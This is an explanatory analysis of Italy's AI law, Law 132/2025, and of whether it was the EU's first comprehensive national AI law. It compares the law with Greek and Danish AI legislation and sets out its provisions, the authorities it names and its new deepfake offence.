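# Italy's Law 132/2025 and the claim that it was the EU's first comprehensive national AI law

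## What was claimed in September 2025, and what EU law leaves to member states

Law 132/2025 is Italy's national law on artificial intelligence (AI). The Italian Senate gave it final approval on 17 September 2025 by 77 votes to 55, with 2 abstentions (Cruciani, 2025, *Intelligenza artificiale, sì alla legge. C'è un miliardo*). The law has 28 articles, with provisions on health care, work, public administration, the courts and criminal law. It operates alongside the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which applies in all 27 member states. On the day of the vote, Reuters called Italy the first EU country with comprehensive AI rules. Law firms, trade publications and members of the Italian government soon made similar but not identical claims.

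### From bill to law

Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's cabinet approved the bill in April 2024. It then needed three readings in parliament, a process Fotina called "tortuous" in *AI, final go-ahead from the Senate*. The Senate approved the bill on 20 March 2025 and the Chamber of Deputies amended it on 25 June, according to the title page of the printed bill (Senato della Repubblica, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025). Because both houses must pass the same text, the amended bill went back to the Senate. The verbatim record of the sitting (Senato della Repubblica, *Resoconto stenografico*, 2025) shows that senators could debate only what the Chamber had changed. One of those changes removed a requirement to run AI systems for public use on servers in Italy.

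The law is dated 23 September 2025, the day it was promulgated. The Gazzetta Ufficiale published it two days later as *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), and it came into force on 10 October. Another member state's law would have to predate one of these dates to count as first, and the choice of date matters only if the two laws are close in time.

### The wordings, from narrow to wide

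One of the earliest versions of the claim was also the most heavily qualified. Reuters' *Italy enacts AI law covering privacy, oversight and child access* (2025) called Italy the "first European Union country with comprehensive AI regulations aligned with" the AI Act. That wording sets two conditions besides EU membership. The rules have to be comprehensive, and Balmer's report gave some idea of what that meant by listing health care, work, public administration, justice, education and sport. They also have to be aligned with the AI Act, which excludes any statute older than the Act, including the 2022 Greek statute that contained rules on AI.

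Other writers linked the law to the AI Act without calling it comprehensive. *Italy* (2025), by the law firm Linklaters, described Italy as the first member state with national legislation that "coherently complements" the Act. Panetta's *Italy becomes first EU member state to pass an AI law*, an opinion piece for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, also described the law as the first national one "complementing" the Act, although its headline lacks that qualification.

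Italian lawyers tended to use the adjective *organica*, which describes a law that treats a subject as a whole and is the nearest Italian equivalent of "comprehensive" here. Cleary Gottlieb's *La nuova legge italiana sull'IA* (2025) described Italy as the first member state with an organic framework law on the development and use of AI. The law professors Resta and Riccio (2025) were more cautious, writing in *Il ddl AI è legge* the day after the vote that the law "aspires" to be the first organic national statute on AI.

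The broadest versions of the claim drop nearly every condition. In the eWEEK article *Italy Leads EU With First National AI Law*, Jackson (2025) described Italy as the first EU country to pass a national law regulating AI. The same sentence mentions the AI Act, but more to place the law in time than to limit the claim. The title of the law firm McDermott's *Italy becomes the first in Europe to set national AI rules* (2025) is broader still, with "Europe" in place of the EU and "rules" in place of a law. In the text, the firm makes the more modest claim that the law is "the first of its kind in the EU" and adds that it creates no compliance obligations beyond those of the AI Act. It is therefore unclear which rules the title means.

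One formulation is hard to place. Liguori (2025), in *New Italian Legislation On Artificial Intelligence*, written for the law firm Withers, credited the Senate with "the first comprehensive national legal framework" on AI and named no region at all. Taken literally, that covers the world. It may only have meant Italy's first. (The piece also calls the statute Law No. 1146/2025; 1146 was the number of the bill.)

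The government's own versions came from two undersecretaries. On 1 October 2025 the magazine *Panorama* published an interview with Alessio Butti, the undersecretary for digital transformation. Da Rold, in *Butti*, opened it by calling Italy the first EU country with a national law "fully aligned" with the AI Act. That sentence is the magazine's, though people often credit it to Butti. His own quoted words come next and describe a turning point that gives innovation a clear perimeter. Alberto Barachini, the undersecretary for information and publishing, said in a statement that the news agency AGI carried on the day of the vote that the law offered safeguards "innovative at world level", and gave the new deepfake offence as the example. His claim is about a single article of the criminal code, and whether it is true doesn't depend on whether the law as a whole was first.

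In the Senate chamber, the opposition described the same text very differently. Luigi Spagnolli of the autonomist group granted that it followed the European guidelines faithfully but dismissed it as a "compitino burocratico", a little piece of bureaucratic homework. Enrico Borghi of Italia Viva complained of its minimalism. Opposition senators have every reason to belittle a government bill, so their criticism is weak evidence about whether the law was comprehensive, but it does show that the description was disputed from the start.

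### What the AI Act asks of each state

Both Spagnolli and Borghi used the verb *recepire*, to transpose, for what Italy was doing with EU law. The verb fits directives, which set a goal and leave each member state to write its own law to reach it. The AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies and public bodies in every member state directly, and national parliaments do not need to copy it into their own law. Law 132/2025 refers to the Act for its definitions of an AI system and an AI model instead of restating them.

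The Act bans a short list of practices and sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. It also requires some transparency about AI-generated content and has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models on which other products run. These rules are harmonised across the Union, so national parliaments have little room to write their own versions. The European Commission alone oversees general-purpose models, and its AI Office oversees most of the systems that a developer builds on its own models. A "comprehensive" national AI law in the EU therefore cannot cover as much as the AI Act does, though it can be broad within the areas the Act leaves to member states.

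The Act still cannot work without some national legislation. Article 70 required every state to designate its authorities by 2 August 2025. According to Pinto (2025), in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a notifying authority approves and monitors the organisations that certify AI systems, while a market surveillance authority checks the systems themselves and can impose penalties. A state that names several market surveillance authorities must make one of them the single point of contact. States may choose bodies that suit their own administration, and most of those with a plan gave the work to existing institutions. Italy chose its digital agency and its cybersecurity agency.

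Article 99 also requires member states to set penalties that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", within the Act's ceilings for fines. Under Article 57, each state must set up at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which developers can test a system before putting it on the market. States may do this jointly.

Most governments were late. A week before the August 2025 deadline, Pinto counted 21 member states that had not submitted a law implementing the AI Act and 13 that had not announced their authorities. Greece was among the 13, even though it had passed a statute on AI in 2022. Pinto worked from public documents, often in machine translation, and two of the 14 national plans in the study, the Bulgarian and the German, had no official endorsement. The figures may therefore be off by a state or two. Still, so few states had acted that a government that passed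 almost any AI law in the summer of 2025 had a fair chance of being among the first.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

Partly because of these delays, the EU amended the Act itself in July 2026 through the "Digital Omnibus on AI", formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to the preamble, the high-risk rules were postponed mainly because technical standards were not ready and states had been slow to set up their authorities. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the Omnibus was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. The transparency duties of Article 50 kept their original date of 2 August 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, though generators already on the market by then had four more months to start marking their output.

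| Date | What takes effect under the amended AI Act |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original list of banned practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Deadline for states to name their authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that produce intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for marking AI output |
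| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for a working national sandbox |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as remote biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices |

When Italy's law came into force in October 2025, the most demanding part of the AI Act did not yet apply, and it still does not. The law was described as "aligned with" the Act, but most of the duties it was aligned with had not yet taken effect.

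### What the Act leaves open

Undersecretary Butti argued for a national law by telling Cruciani that the EU regulation covers only some AI questions. He said the Italian law sets rules in defence, security and criminal liability, which lie outside the Union's competence.

On criminal law, this is roughly right but somewhat overstated. The AI Act regulates systems and those who supply or use them, while national criminal codes mainly determine whether someone who circulates a fake video goes to prison. The Omnibus does not change this. Its new bans do not stop a state from prosecuting the same conduct under its own criminal law, provided nobody is punished twice for the same act, and they do not affect a person's national remedies for misuse of their image. Italy was free to create a general deepfake offence, but EU law already covered some of the same conduct. The Omnibus preamble refers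 to two directives, 2011/93 on child sexual abuse and 2024/1385 on violence against women, that oblige states to criminalise certain acts.

Defence and security are a weaker example. The AI Act exempts military and national-security uses, but Article 6 of Law 132/2025 also excludes most of them from the Italian law's scope and requires the excluded uses to respect constitutional rights.

Beyond these areas, a state can decide what a doctor or a judge may delegate to a machine, adjust its copyright law, or put public money into AI companies. In these matters, a national law can differ most from one that only implements EU law.

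### Delegations and legislative decrees

An Italian statute may also delegate much of its content to the government. Parliament sets the subject, the limits and the deadline, and the government writes the detailed rules in a legislative decree, which has the same force as an act of parliament. The official title of Law 132/2025 begins "Provisions and delegations to the Government", and the delegations deserve as much attention as the provisions.

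Article 24 gives the government twelve months from the law's entry into force to adopt one or more decrees that adapt Italian law to the AI Act. The government must first obtain opinions from parliamentary committees, the data protection authority and a conference of national, regional and local government. Parliament also set requirements for the decrees, including that they give the authorities all the supervisory and inspection powers in the AI Act and the power to impose fines within the limits of the AI Act's Article 99.

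A separate delegation, also lasting twelve months, covers the unlawful development and use of AI. Under it, the government must, among other things, draft new offences for people who create a concrete danger to life or to the security of the state by failing to adopt safety measures, and reconsider who must prove what when an injured person sues. The committees have sixty days to respond to these decrees, after which the government may proceed without their response. If that period ends in the last thirty days before the deadline, or after it, the government gets sixty more days.

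As of 10 October 2025, Italy had named its authorities by statute, but most of their powers and the scale of penalties had yet to be defined. The deepfake offence applied immediately. Anyone comparing Italy with another country has to decide whether to count provisions that only call for later legislation.

### Three senses of "first"

The broadest claim is that Italy was the first EU country to regulate AI, meaning the first to pass a statute with binding AI rules. Any earlier national statute that imposed an enforceable duty specific to AI would disprove this, even if it was short, also covered other subjects, or was not aligned with the AI Act.

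Saying that the law "complements" the Act suggests a claim to be the **first implementing law**, meaning a national law that sets out the authorities and penalties the AI Act requires and adds little else. Denmark passed such a law in 2025, so the claim depends on which law came first. It also depends on what each law contains, because a law that names authorities but postpones the penalties only partly implements the Act.

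"Comprehensive" and *organica* suggest the **first cross-sector AI law**, meaning a single national law with AI rules for several fields, such as health, work, courts and crime. This is the most natural reading of what Reuters wrote. It is also the hardest to test, because no EU text defines how many fields such a law must cover, or whether a field counts if the law only states a principle for it or leaves the rules to a future decree.

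## AI laws in other member states before Italy's, 2022 to August 2025

Greece and Denmark both had AI legislation before Italy, whether one counts from signature or from entry into force. The Greek president signed Law 4961/2022 on 26 July 2022, more than three years before Italy promulgated Law 132/2025. Denmark's Act 467 received royal assent on 14 May 2025 and came into force on 2 August, almost ten weeks before the Italian law did.

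Greece's law, passed when the AI Act was still a proposal, created new duties for public bodies and companies that use AI. Denmark's law set up enforcement of one part of the AI Act and added hardly any rules of its own.

### Greece: an AI chapter in a technology law

Greece's Law 4961/2022 covers many subjects besides AI. The Hellenic Parliament's official title for it is *Αναδυόμενες τεχνολογίες πληροφορικής και επικοινωνιών, ενίσχυση της ψηφιακής διακυβέρνησης και άλλες διατάξεις* ("Emerging information and communication technologies, strengthening of digital governance and other provisions"). Of its 116 articles, Articles 3 to 14 deal with AI. Other chapters, which EY's *L. 4961/2022* summarises in English, cover connected devices, postal drones, blockchain contracts and 3D printing. The law also amends the rules for a national register of lifts and introduces a disability card. Most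 of it took effect on publication, on 27 July 2022, but the AI chapter took effect on 1 January 2023.

The Greek government chose to legislate before the EU did. The minister for digital governance defended the choice in parliament by citing the "Collingridge dilemma", according to *A unified framework for emerging technologies in Greece* (2022), a commentary by Spiros Tassis for EFDPO, a European federation of data protection officers. The dilemma is that legislators know too little about a new technology to regulate it well, but by the time its harms are visible, developers, investors and users depend on it and resist control. Tassis called the resulting law "one of the first unified frameworks on emerging technologies within the EU", which is a claim about technology law in general rather than AI law.

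### What Greek public bodies must do

Article 4 contains the strictest rule. A public body may use AI to make or support a decision that affects the rights of an individual or company only if a specific statute expressly provides for that use and contains suitable safeguards. The rule does not apply to the defence ministry, the ministry responsible for the police, the bodies either ministry supervises, or the intelligence service.

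Before such a system goes live, the body must also carry out an algorithmic impact assessment. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management* (2023), an entry in an EU agency's database of employment law, lists what the assessment has to consider:

- the purpose of the system and the public interest it serves
- its capabilities, technical characteristics and operating parameters
- the kinds of decision it will make or support
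- the data it collects, processes or produces
- the risks to the rights and interests of the people affected
- the expected benefit to society, weighed against the risks, especially for ethnic, social and age groups and for people with disabilities or chronic illness

This is separate from the impact assessment that EU data protection law may require for the same system.

Article 6 requires the body to tell the public when the system started operating, how it works, what decisions it contributes to and whether an impact assessment took place. The body must also ensure that the person concerned can learn, in an understandable form, which parameters the decision was based on. In 2024 Greece's highest administrative court reached a similar position on general rule-of-law grounds. According to the Greece chapter of Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), the court held that the administration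 must explain the key steps and variables in a calculation, whether the calculation is partly or fully automated.

Each public body must keep a register of these systems and update it by 1 March every year and whenever it starts using a new one. It must also write suppliers' duties into its tender documents and contracts. A contractor that designs or develops an AI system must deliver it on terms that let the public body study how it works, improve it and publish the improvements.

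Enforcement against public bodies is fairly weak. The National Transparency Authority can investigate complaints about breaches of Article 6 and ask to see a body's register, but the AI chapter sets no fine for a public body that skips the impact assessment or uses a system without the required statute.

### What Greek companies must do

The law is stricter for private employers. Article 9, translated into English in Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making*, covers any private company that uses AI in decisions about hiring, evaluation or working conditions. Before first using it, the company must give every worker or applicant clear information, including at least the parameters on which the decision is based. It must also follow workplace anti-discrimination rules. Digital platforms must give the same information to the people who work through them,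 including the self-employed.

An employer that fails to inform its workers faces an administrative fine of €300 to €50,000 and may have to temporarily close a department or the whole company, according to *New rules in force for the use of Artificial Intelligence*, a client note from the law firm Zeya. The criminal penalties are six months to five years in prison and a fine of at least €900. Zeya lists these penalties after describing all the private-sector duties together, but in the statute they apply only to the duty to inform workers and applicants.

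Article 10 also requires medium-sized and large companies to keep an electronic register of the AI systems they use to profile consumers or to evaluate staff and other people who work with them. EY's summary describes this as a register of the AI systems a company uses, which is broader than the text. These companies must also have a written policy on the ethical use of data, and describe it in their corporate governance statement if they publish one. Article 10 itself sets no penalty for breaching these duties.

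### A law on AI that does not define AI

Neither the AI chapter nor the law's list of definitions defines "AI system". The list, in Article 31, has thirty entries, including "blockchain", "smart contract" and "3D scanner", but it applies only to the part of the law on other technologies. Zeya notes the omission in a footnote, and the Greek chapter of a Legal 500 country guide states that Greek legislation has no definition of the term. According to Tassis, the law leaves the term undefined to avoid overlapping with the coming AI Act.

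The omission made the law harder to apply. A company that ranked job applicants with a simple scoring formula in 2023 could not tell from the text whether Article 9 covered it. Zeya's advice to audit all systems and tools for AI use assumed that a company could recognise AI. According to Legal 500, Greek practice now accepts the AI Act's definition. Because Italy legislated later, it could refer to that definition.

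The duties applied even without a definition of AI. Many systems, such as software trained on past hiring decisions, would count as AI under any reasonable definition, and a Greek employer that used one without telling applicants was breaking the law from January 2023.

### Was the Greek law comprehensive?

The case for calling Greece's Law 4961/2022 a comprehensive AI law is stronger than most 2025 coverage of Italy's law suggests. The Greek law binds the public and private sectors and covers employment, consumer profiling and public procurement. It also created a ministerial committee to coordinate the national AI strategy, a second committee to monitor progress, and an observatory that must publish reports every January and July. EY described the law as "a coherent legislative framework" for AI and the other technologies, and lawyers later described Italy's law in similar terms.

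The Greek government also treats the chapter as its existing AI law. The Ministry of Digital Governance's *Ανάλυση συνεπειών ρύθμισης* (impact analysis) for a 2026 bill to apply the AI Act listed Articles 3 to 14 of the 2022 law as legislation already in place. The ministry added that these articles no longer fully met the needs the AI Act had created.

The Greek law's rules for public bodies apply by type of user, not by field, so a public body that works in health care is not exempt just because the law has no article on hospitals. The usual objection, that the law has nothing on health care or the courts, is therefore true only of its headings. The law does lack rules written for a particular field, such as what a doctor or a judge may leave to AI. Whether a cross-sector AI law needs such rules depends on the definition, but descriptions of Italy's law in 2025 relied heavily on its list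 of fields.

Greek and Italian law differ more on criminal matters. Legal 500 reports that Greek criminal law has no provisions specific to AI and that general civil law governs compensation for harm. Greece created no new offence comparable to Italy's deepfake offence, but an employer that conceals its use of AI from workers can face prosecution under Greek labour law.

Italy's law is also narrower than the AI Act, so Chambers' description of the Greek framework as "obviously less broad and comprehensive than the AI Act" does little to distinguish the two. The missing detail described in the same guide is stronger evidence against calling the Greek law comprehensive. Article 113 provided for a presidential decree and ministerial decisions to fill in the AI chapter. The decree was meant to specify the safeguards for people affected by public-sector AI, and one of the decisions was to set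 out what a company's data ethics policy must contain. As of May 2026, Chambers found that work on these measures appeared to have stopped, and suggested that the EU's Digital Omnibus might be the reason. The Omnibus can explain only part of the delay, since the European Commission did not propose it until 2025 and the Greek chapter took effect at the start of 2023.

The Greek law covered a broad range of parties but said little about any one field, and AI was only one of its subjects. Someone who reserves "comprehensive" for a statute devoted to AI, with rules for each field, can fairly exclude it.

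### Which claims the Greek law defeats

Article 9 is an enforceable duty specific to AI, backed by an inspectorate and fines, and it applied more than two and a half years before Law 132/2025 came into force. eWEEK's broader claim that Italy was the first EU country to regulate AI is therefore wrong.

The Greek law also still had effect in September 2025. Chambers noted in May 2026 that Greece had never formally repealed it. The AI Act takes precedence where the two conflict. In Chambers' view, the Greek rules still matter for systems below the AI Act's high-risk threshold, for the duty to inform workers and for the registers.

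Reuters' more careful wording is still accurate because it covers only laws that align with the EU's AI Act, although Chambers finds that the Greek law largely shares the Act's priorities on transparency.

Law 4961/2022 was also not an implementing law, because the AI Act did not yet exist and the law could not name authorities or penalties under it. In November 2024, Greece's digital ministry listed four bodies that protect fundamental rights, as the AI Act requires, including the data protection authority and the ombudsman. According to Chambers, Greece had still not designated the market surveillance and notifying authorities in May 2026.

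### Denmark: enforcing the bans

For the claim about implementing laws, Italy's relevant rival is Denmark, whose parliament, the Folketing, passed Act 467 on 8 May 2025. The act, Folketinget's *Lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2025) ("Act on supplementary provisions to the regulation on artificial intelligence"), has thirteen short sections, followed by a complete reprint of the AI Act. According to a footnote, the reprint is included for practical reasons and doesn't affect the AI Act's direct force in Denmark.

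The Danish act's purpose was narrow from the start. *Skriftlig fremsættelse* (Olsen, 2025), the digital minister's written introduction of the bill, described it as a framework for Danish supervision of banned AI systems. The act divides that supervision among three existing bodies.

| Authority | What it supervises |
|---|---|
| Agency for Digital Government | Bans on harmful manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, social scoring, scraping facial images to build databases, and emotion recognition at work or in education |
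| Data Protection Agency | Bans on predicting crime from profiling alone and on using biometric data to infer traits such as race or religion |
| Court Administration | Courts' use of banned AI practices in their administrative work |

The Agency for Digital Government is also the notifying authority and the single point of contact. When a court uses AI in its judicial work, the court itself rules on any question of compliance, and the parties can appeal.

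The authorities can demand information, enter business premises without a court order, examine an AI system on site and publish their decisions. They can also order a company to comply, or temporarily ban it from supplying a system that may pose a risk.

Anyone who breaks one of the bans, misleads the authorities, obstructs an inspection or ignores an order faces a criminal fine. The act does not specify amounts. The minister may allow the authorities to settle certain cases without a trial if the offender admits the breach and agrees to pay. The limitation period is five years.

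The Danish act introduces almost nothing new for companies that use AI except a duty to cooperate with inspectors, since the bans come from the AI Act. It has no rules on what doctors or employers may do with AI, and its provisions on courts only determine who supervises them. It is therefore an implementing law rather than a cross-sector one.

The Danish law did not implement the whole AI Act, and it has no arrangements for supervising high-risk systems or for a regulatory sandbox. On 16 September 2025, the day before the Italian Senate's final vote, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, the Danish agency, began consulting on a second bill that would also cover high-risk systems and was planned to take effect on 2 August 2026 (*Høring over udkast til forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser*, 2025). Denmark still met the EU's deadline to the day and had covered most of what a national authority could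 enforce in August 2025, because the bans already applied then and the high-risk rules did not.

The Danish act weakens the claim that Italy's law was the first to "complement" the AI Act. Its first section states that it supplements the AI Act, and it had been in force for more than six weeks when the Italian Senate voted. It also included working penalties, which Italy left to a later decree. Panetta's version of the claim is wrong on any ordinary reading. Linklaters' version has a little more room for argument because it includes the word "coherently". The Danish act's thirteen sections on enforcement could be said to supplement the AI Act without complementing it across a range of fields. But that makes the claim about breadth, so whether Italy was first again depends on what counts as comprehensive.

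### A count of national AI laws in September 2025

In the month of the Italian vote, a survey of 18 EU countries by Cullen International, a firm that monitors regulation, found that only Denmark and Italy had a national AI law in place. Germany, Luxembourg, Poland, Slovakia and Spain had bills under discussion.

Cullen's survey covered 18 of the 27 member states and counted only laws proposed or adopted to apply the AI Act. The public summary does not list the 18, but Greece's 2022 statute would not have qualified even if Greece was among them. The survey is good evidence that implementing laws were rare in September 2025, but it cannot show that Italy was the first country with AI legislation. It is evidence against Italy being the first to implement the Act, because Denmark is on the same short list with an earlier date.

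Cullen also reported that Spain and Poland had established new bodies to supervise AI. A country could evidently set up part of its enforcement system before it had a general AI law. Poland's place in both groups is a little puzzling, but its new body may have existed only in the bill.

### Narrower rules

Some national rules are older than the Greek AI chapter but are hard to describe as AI laws. Baker McKenzie quotes Article 52 of Greece's Law 4624/2019, which prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have adverse legal effects, unless national or EU law allows them with safeguards such as human intervention. The article covers some uses of AI without mentioning it, and would apply equally to an ordinary computer program. It also follows an EU directive on data protection in policing and criminal justice, so other member states had to adopt similar rules. If Article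 52 counted as AI regulation, those rules would too, and there would be little point in asking which country came first.

Greece's Law 4784/2021 is more relevant but covers only one application. Chambers describes it as a framework for testing driverless vehicles, used for an autonomous bus programme in Trikala. Law 5110/2024 set up an AI department within the Greek defence general staff and places no duties on companies or the public.

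## What Law 132/2025 says

Given the Greek and Danish laws, Italy's best remaining claim is that it passed the EU's first cross-sector AI law. Whether that claim holds depends on what the law's 28 articles do. Some only state aims. Others changed the legal position of doctors, judges, professionals and people who circulate fake videos, with effect from the day the law came into force. Two leave large subjects to the government.

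### The Commission's objections

The Italian government wrote its bill before the AI Act was final. A research dossier by the Camera dei deputati records that the bill reached the Senate on 20 May 2024, the day before EU governments adopted the Act. According to *Principi e finalità della legge italiana*, a commentary on Article 1, the first version of that article required respect for EU law only in general terms, and a parliamentary amendment later tied the law to the AI Act by name.

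EU states must notify the European Commission of draft technical rules, including rules for online services, and wait at least three months before adopting them. Italy notified the Commission of the bill on 2 August 2024. On 4 November the Commission replied with a "detailed opinion", which is a formal objection. According to Agrati (2025), in *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche*, the Commission warned in the opinion that Italy risked infringement proceedings if it ignored the objections.

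The opinion concerned two provisions. Draft Article 5 steered public procurement towards AI suppliers that keep "critical" data in data centres in Italy. This provision was vague and hard to reconcile with free movement inside the EU. Draft Article 23 required broadcasters and streaming services to mark the start and end of AI-made content with a visible "IA", and required video platforms to let users declare such content. Article 50 of the AI Act already covers the labelling of AI output, and a member state may not restate or tighten a rule that applies directly. Burelli (2025), in *Ancora sul “ddl intelligenza artificiale”*, thought that removing the labelling rule was urgent. Burelli and Agrati both took the scope of the opinion from a parliamentary record, so much of the legal reasoning here is theirs, and the Commission may have argued differently.

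The Senate deleted Article 23 in March 2025. It kept the procurement clause but changed "critical" data to "strategic" data, and public bodies now "may" favour Italian data centres. Agrati still sees a preference based on nationality in the clause. The Senate also replaced the bill's own definition of "AI model" with the AI Act's and shortened the list of what hospitals must tell patients about AI.

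According to the Senate's verbatim record, Mariastella Gelmini praised the bill in the final debate for a provision on watermarking AI content. However, the Senate had removed the labelling article six months earlier.

### No new obligations?

Under Article 3(5), the law "produces no new obligations" beyond those in the AI Act for AI systems and general-purpose models. The printed bill, which sets the Senate and Chamber versions side by side, shows that the clause was already in the Senate's text of March 2025, and it seems to have been added during that first reading. The timing suggests a concession to the Commission, though Agrati's account of the changes does not mention it.

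Taken literally, Article 3(5) contradicts other parts of the law. Article 13 requires lawyers, accountants and other professionals to tell clients which AI systems they use, and the AI Act has no such general duty. The two articles are consistent if Article 3(5) only protects AI products and their suppliers from extra Italian requirements, so that people who use AI at work could still be given new duties. But the AI Act also regulates professional users, which it calls "deployers", so a lawyer accused of hiding the use of a chatbot could argue that the Italian duty goes too far.

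### Principles and binding rules

The first six articles consist mostly of principles. AI must respect fundamental rights, human autonomy, transparency and security, among other things, and must not expose democratic debate to "unlawful interference". Senator Orfeo Mazzella of the Five Star Movement asked who would decide what counts as unlawful interference, and who would monitor and punish it. The law does not specify who would do any of this. Judges can use the principles to interpret other rules, but the articles do not empower any authority to fine anyone for breaching them.

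The second chapter sets the rules for particular fields. The main ones took effect on 10 October 2025, according to the text in the Gazzetta Ufficiale.

| Who | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Doctors (Article 7) | AI may support prevention, diagnosis and treatment, but the decision stays with the doctor. Patients have a right to know that AI is in use. |
| Employers (Article 11) | They must inform workers about the use of AI in the cases set out in a 1997 decree. |
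| Professionals (Article 13) | They may use AI only for supporting tasks, their own intellectual work must predominate, and they must tell clients in plain language what they use. |
| Public bodies (Article 14) | AI may only support a decision, and a person remains solely responsible for it. People affected must be able to find out how the system works. |
| Judges (Article 15) | They alone interpret the law, assess facts and evidence, and issue rulings. |

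None of these articles has its own penalty. A patient or client would have to rely on existing remedies, such as a negligence claim or a complaint to a professional body.

The employers' duty also builds on an earlier Italian rule. Article 11 refers to a provision that Italy added to the 1997 decree in 2022, which covers fully automated systems for making decisions about workers or monitoring them. A tool that only advises a manager may not be covered. The older Greek law is stronger on this point, because its duty to inform workers applies to AI used in decisions about them and comes with its own fines.

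The original bill allowed courts to use AI only to organise and simplify their work and to research case law. The final text drops that list, which leaves room for other uses, but reserves the decision itself to the judge. Until the AI Act is fully in operation, the justice ministry must authorise any trial or use of AI in the ordinary courts. Article 17 assigns lawsuits about how an AI system works to the *tribunale*, the main court of first instance, so justices of the peace cannot hear them.

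Medical researchers gained more from the law than most groups. Article 8 declares that processing health data to build medical AI is of significant public interest. Public bodies, non-profit organisations and research hospitals, along with private health companies that work with them, may reuse patient data without asking for consent again if they remove direct identifiers. They can inform patients through a general notice on a website. They must notify the data protection authority, the Garante, and may start after thirty days unless it blocks them. The Senate's version also required approval by an ethics committee, but the Chamber removed that requirement. Mazzella objected that this left patients with little more than the right to complain afterwards.

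### What the law leaves for later

Article 16 gives the government twelve months to write rules on the data, algorithms and mathematical methods used to train AI systems. The government must identify the situations that need rules, set out the rights and duties of anyone who uses such material for training, and provide for damages, injunctions and penalties. Disputes will go to the specialised business courts. Like Article 3(5), Article 16 forbids further obligations in areas that the AI Act covers.

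The list in Article 24 is much longer. Besides the supervisory powers and new offences already described, it calls for rules on the use of AI by police and in criminal investigations, and for ways to block and remove unlawful AI-generated content. It also provides for training in schools, universities and the professions, and for fees that professionals can adjust to the risks of using AI. Parliament gave hardly any direction on police use.

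The law leaves smaller matters to ministers and the health services agency, AGENAS. The health minister had 120 days to issue simplified rules on personal data in research, and the labour minister had 90 days to set the membership of an observatory on AI at work. Article 10 creates a national AI platform to give doctors non-binding suggestions, but leaves AGENAS to specify the platform's services and the data it will process.

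### The authorities

Article 20 names two national AI authorities. AgID, the government's digital agency, is the notifying authority. ACN, the cybersecurity agency, is the market surveillance authority and the single point of contact with the EU. The Bank of Italy, the securities regulator CONSOB and the insurance regulator IVASS supervise AI in the financial sector, as the AI Act allows. The Garante and the communications regulator AGCOM keep their existing powers.

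AgID and ACN are government agencies, and several senators wanted an independent authority. Marco Lombardo of the centrist party Azione objected to giving the work to agencies "made and appointed by the Government". Licia Ronzulli, speaking for the governing party Forza Italia, told the Senate that the law provided for an independent supervisory body, but Article 20 creates no new body. The AI Act requires national authorities to exercise their powers independently, whatever their legal form. Designating government agencies is therefore not unlawful in itself, but Italy has to show that they are independent of ministers.

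### One billion euros, mostly not new

Article 23 authorises up to €1 billion, the law's largest figure, for investment in companies working on AI, cybersecurity, quantum technology and telecommunications. The state would buy stakes in small and medium-sized firms and in larger ones that could become "national technology champions". The money comes from a venture capital fund that a budget law set up in 2018.

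Article 21 gives the foreign ministry €300,000 a year in 2025 and 2026 to experiment with AI in its services. Article 27 bars the rest of the law from adding any cost to the public finances, so the authorities, ministries and courts must do everything else with the staff and money they already have.

Lorenzo Basso of the Democratic Party told the Senate that the law did not allocate a single euro. He compared the €1 billion to Mussolini's tanks, which the regime supposedly moved from place to place to make them look more numerous. Andrea De Priamo of Brothers of Italy, Meloni's party, answered that the government had put in a billion and its predecessors had not. Basso's claim was closer to the text, although the law does allocate €600,000. The billion is a promise to direct an existing fund towards AI, which may still matter to the companies that receive the investment.

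### The deepfake offence

Article 26 adds Article 612-quater to the criminal code. The new article makes it a crime to cause a person unjust harm, such as damage to their reputation, by handing over, publishing or otherwise distributing images, video or voices without that person's consent. The material must have been falsified or altered with AI and be able to deceive people about whether it is genuine. The sentence is one to five years in prison.

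The offence requires sharing a deepfake and causing harm by doing so. A man who generates a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it on his own computer does not commit it, but he may if he sends the image to a single friend and the colleague suffers harm as a result. The article also covers non-sexual material, so a cloned recording of a shopkeeper insulting customers could qualify. It does not cover a montage made by hand in ordinary photo-editing software, because that involves no AI, and it does not cover written text.

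The requirement that the material be able to deceive causes victims the most difficulty. Prosecutors do not have to show that any viewer believed the fake. But if a pornographic video is clearly labelled as AI-generated, or is too crude to convince anyone, the defence can argue that the offence does not apply, however humiliating the video is.

Prosecutors normally need a complaint from the victim. The article sets no special deadline, so the ordinary limit of three months from learning of the offence applies. They can act without a complaint in three situations:

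- the deepfake is connected with another offence that they can prosecute without one
- the victim is incapable because of age or infirmity
- the target is a public authority and the reason is the work it does

Ronzulli called the offence an absolute novelty even internationally, much as Undersecretary Barachini did. That is an exaggeration, since France had already criminalised circulating some AI-generated images and recordings of people without their consent in May 2024. Julia Unterberger of the autonomist group welcomed the Italian offence as a step against the abuse of women but wanted platform operators to be criminally liable too, which Law 132/2025 does not provide for.

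### Heavier sentences for using AI

Article 26 also adds a general aggravating circumstance to the criminal code, which can lengthen the sentence for almost any crime. It applies only if AI was an "insidious means" of committing the crime, hindered public or private defence against it, or made its consequences worse.

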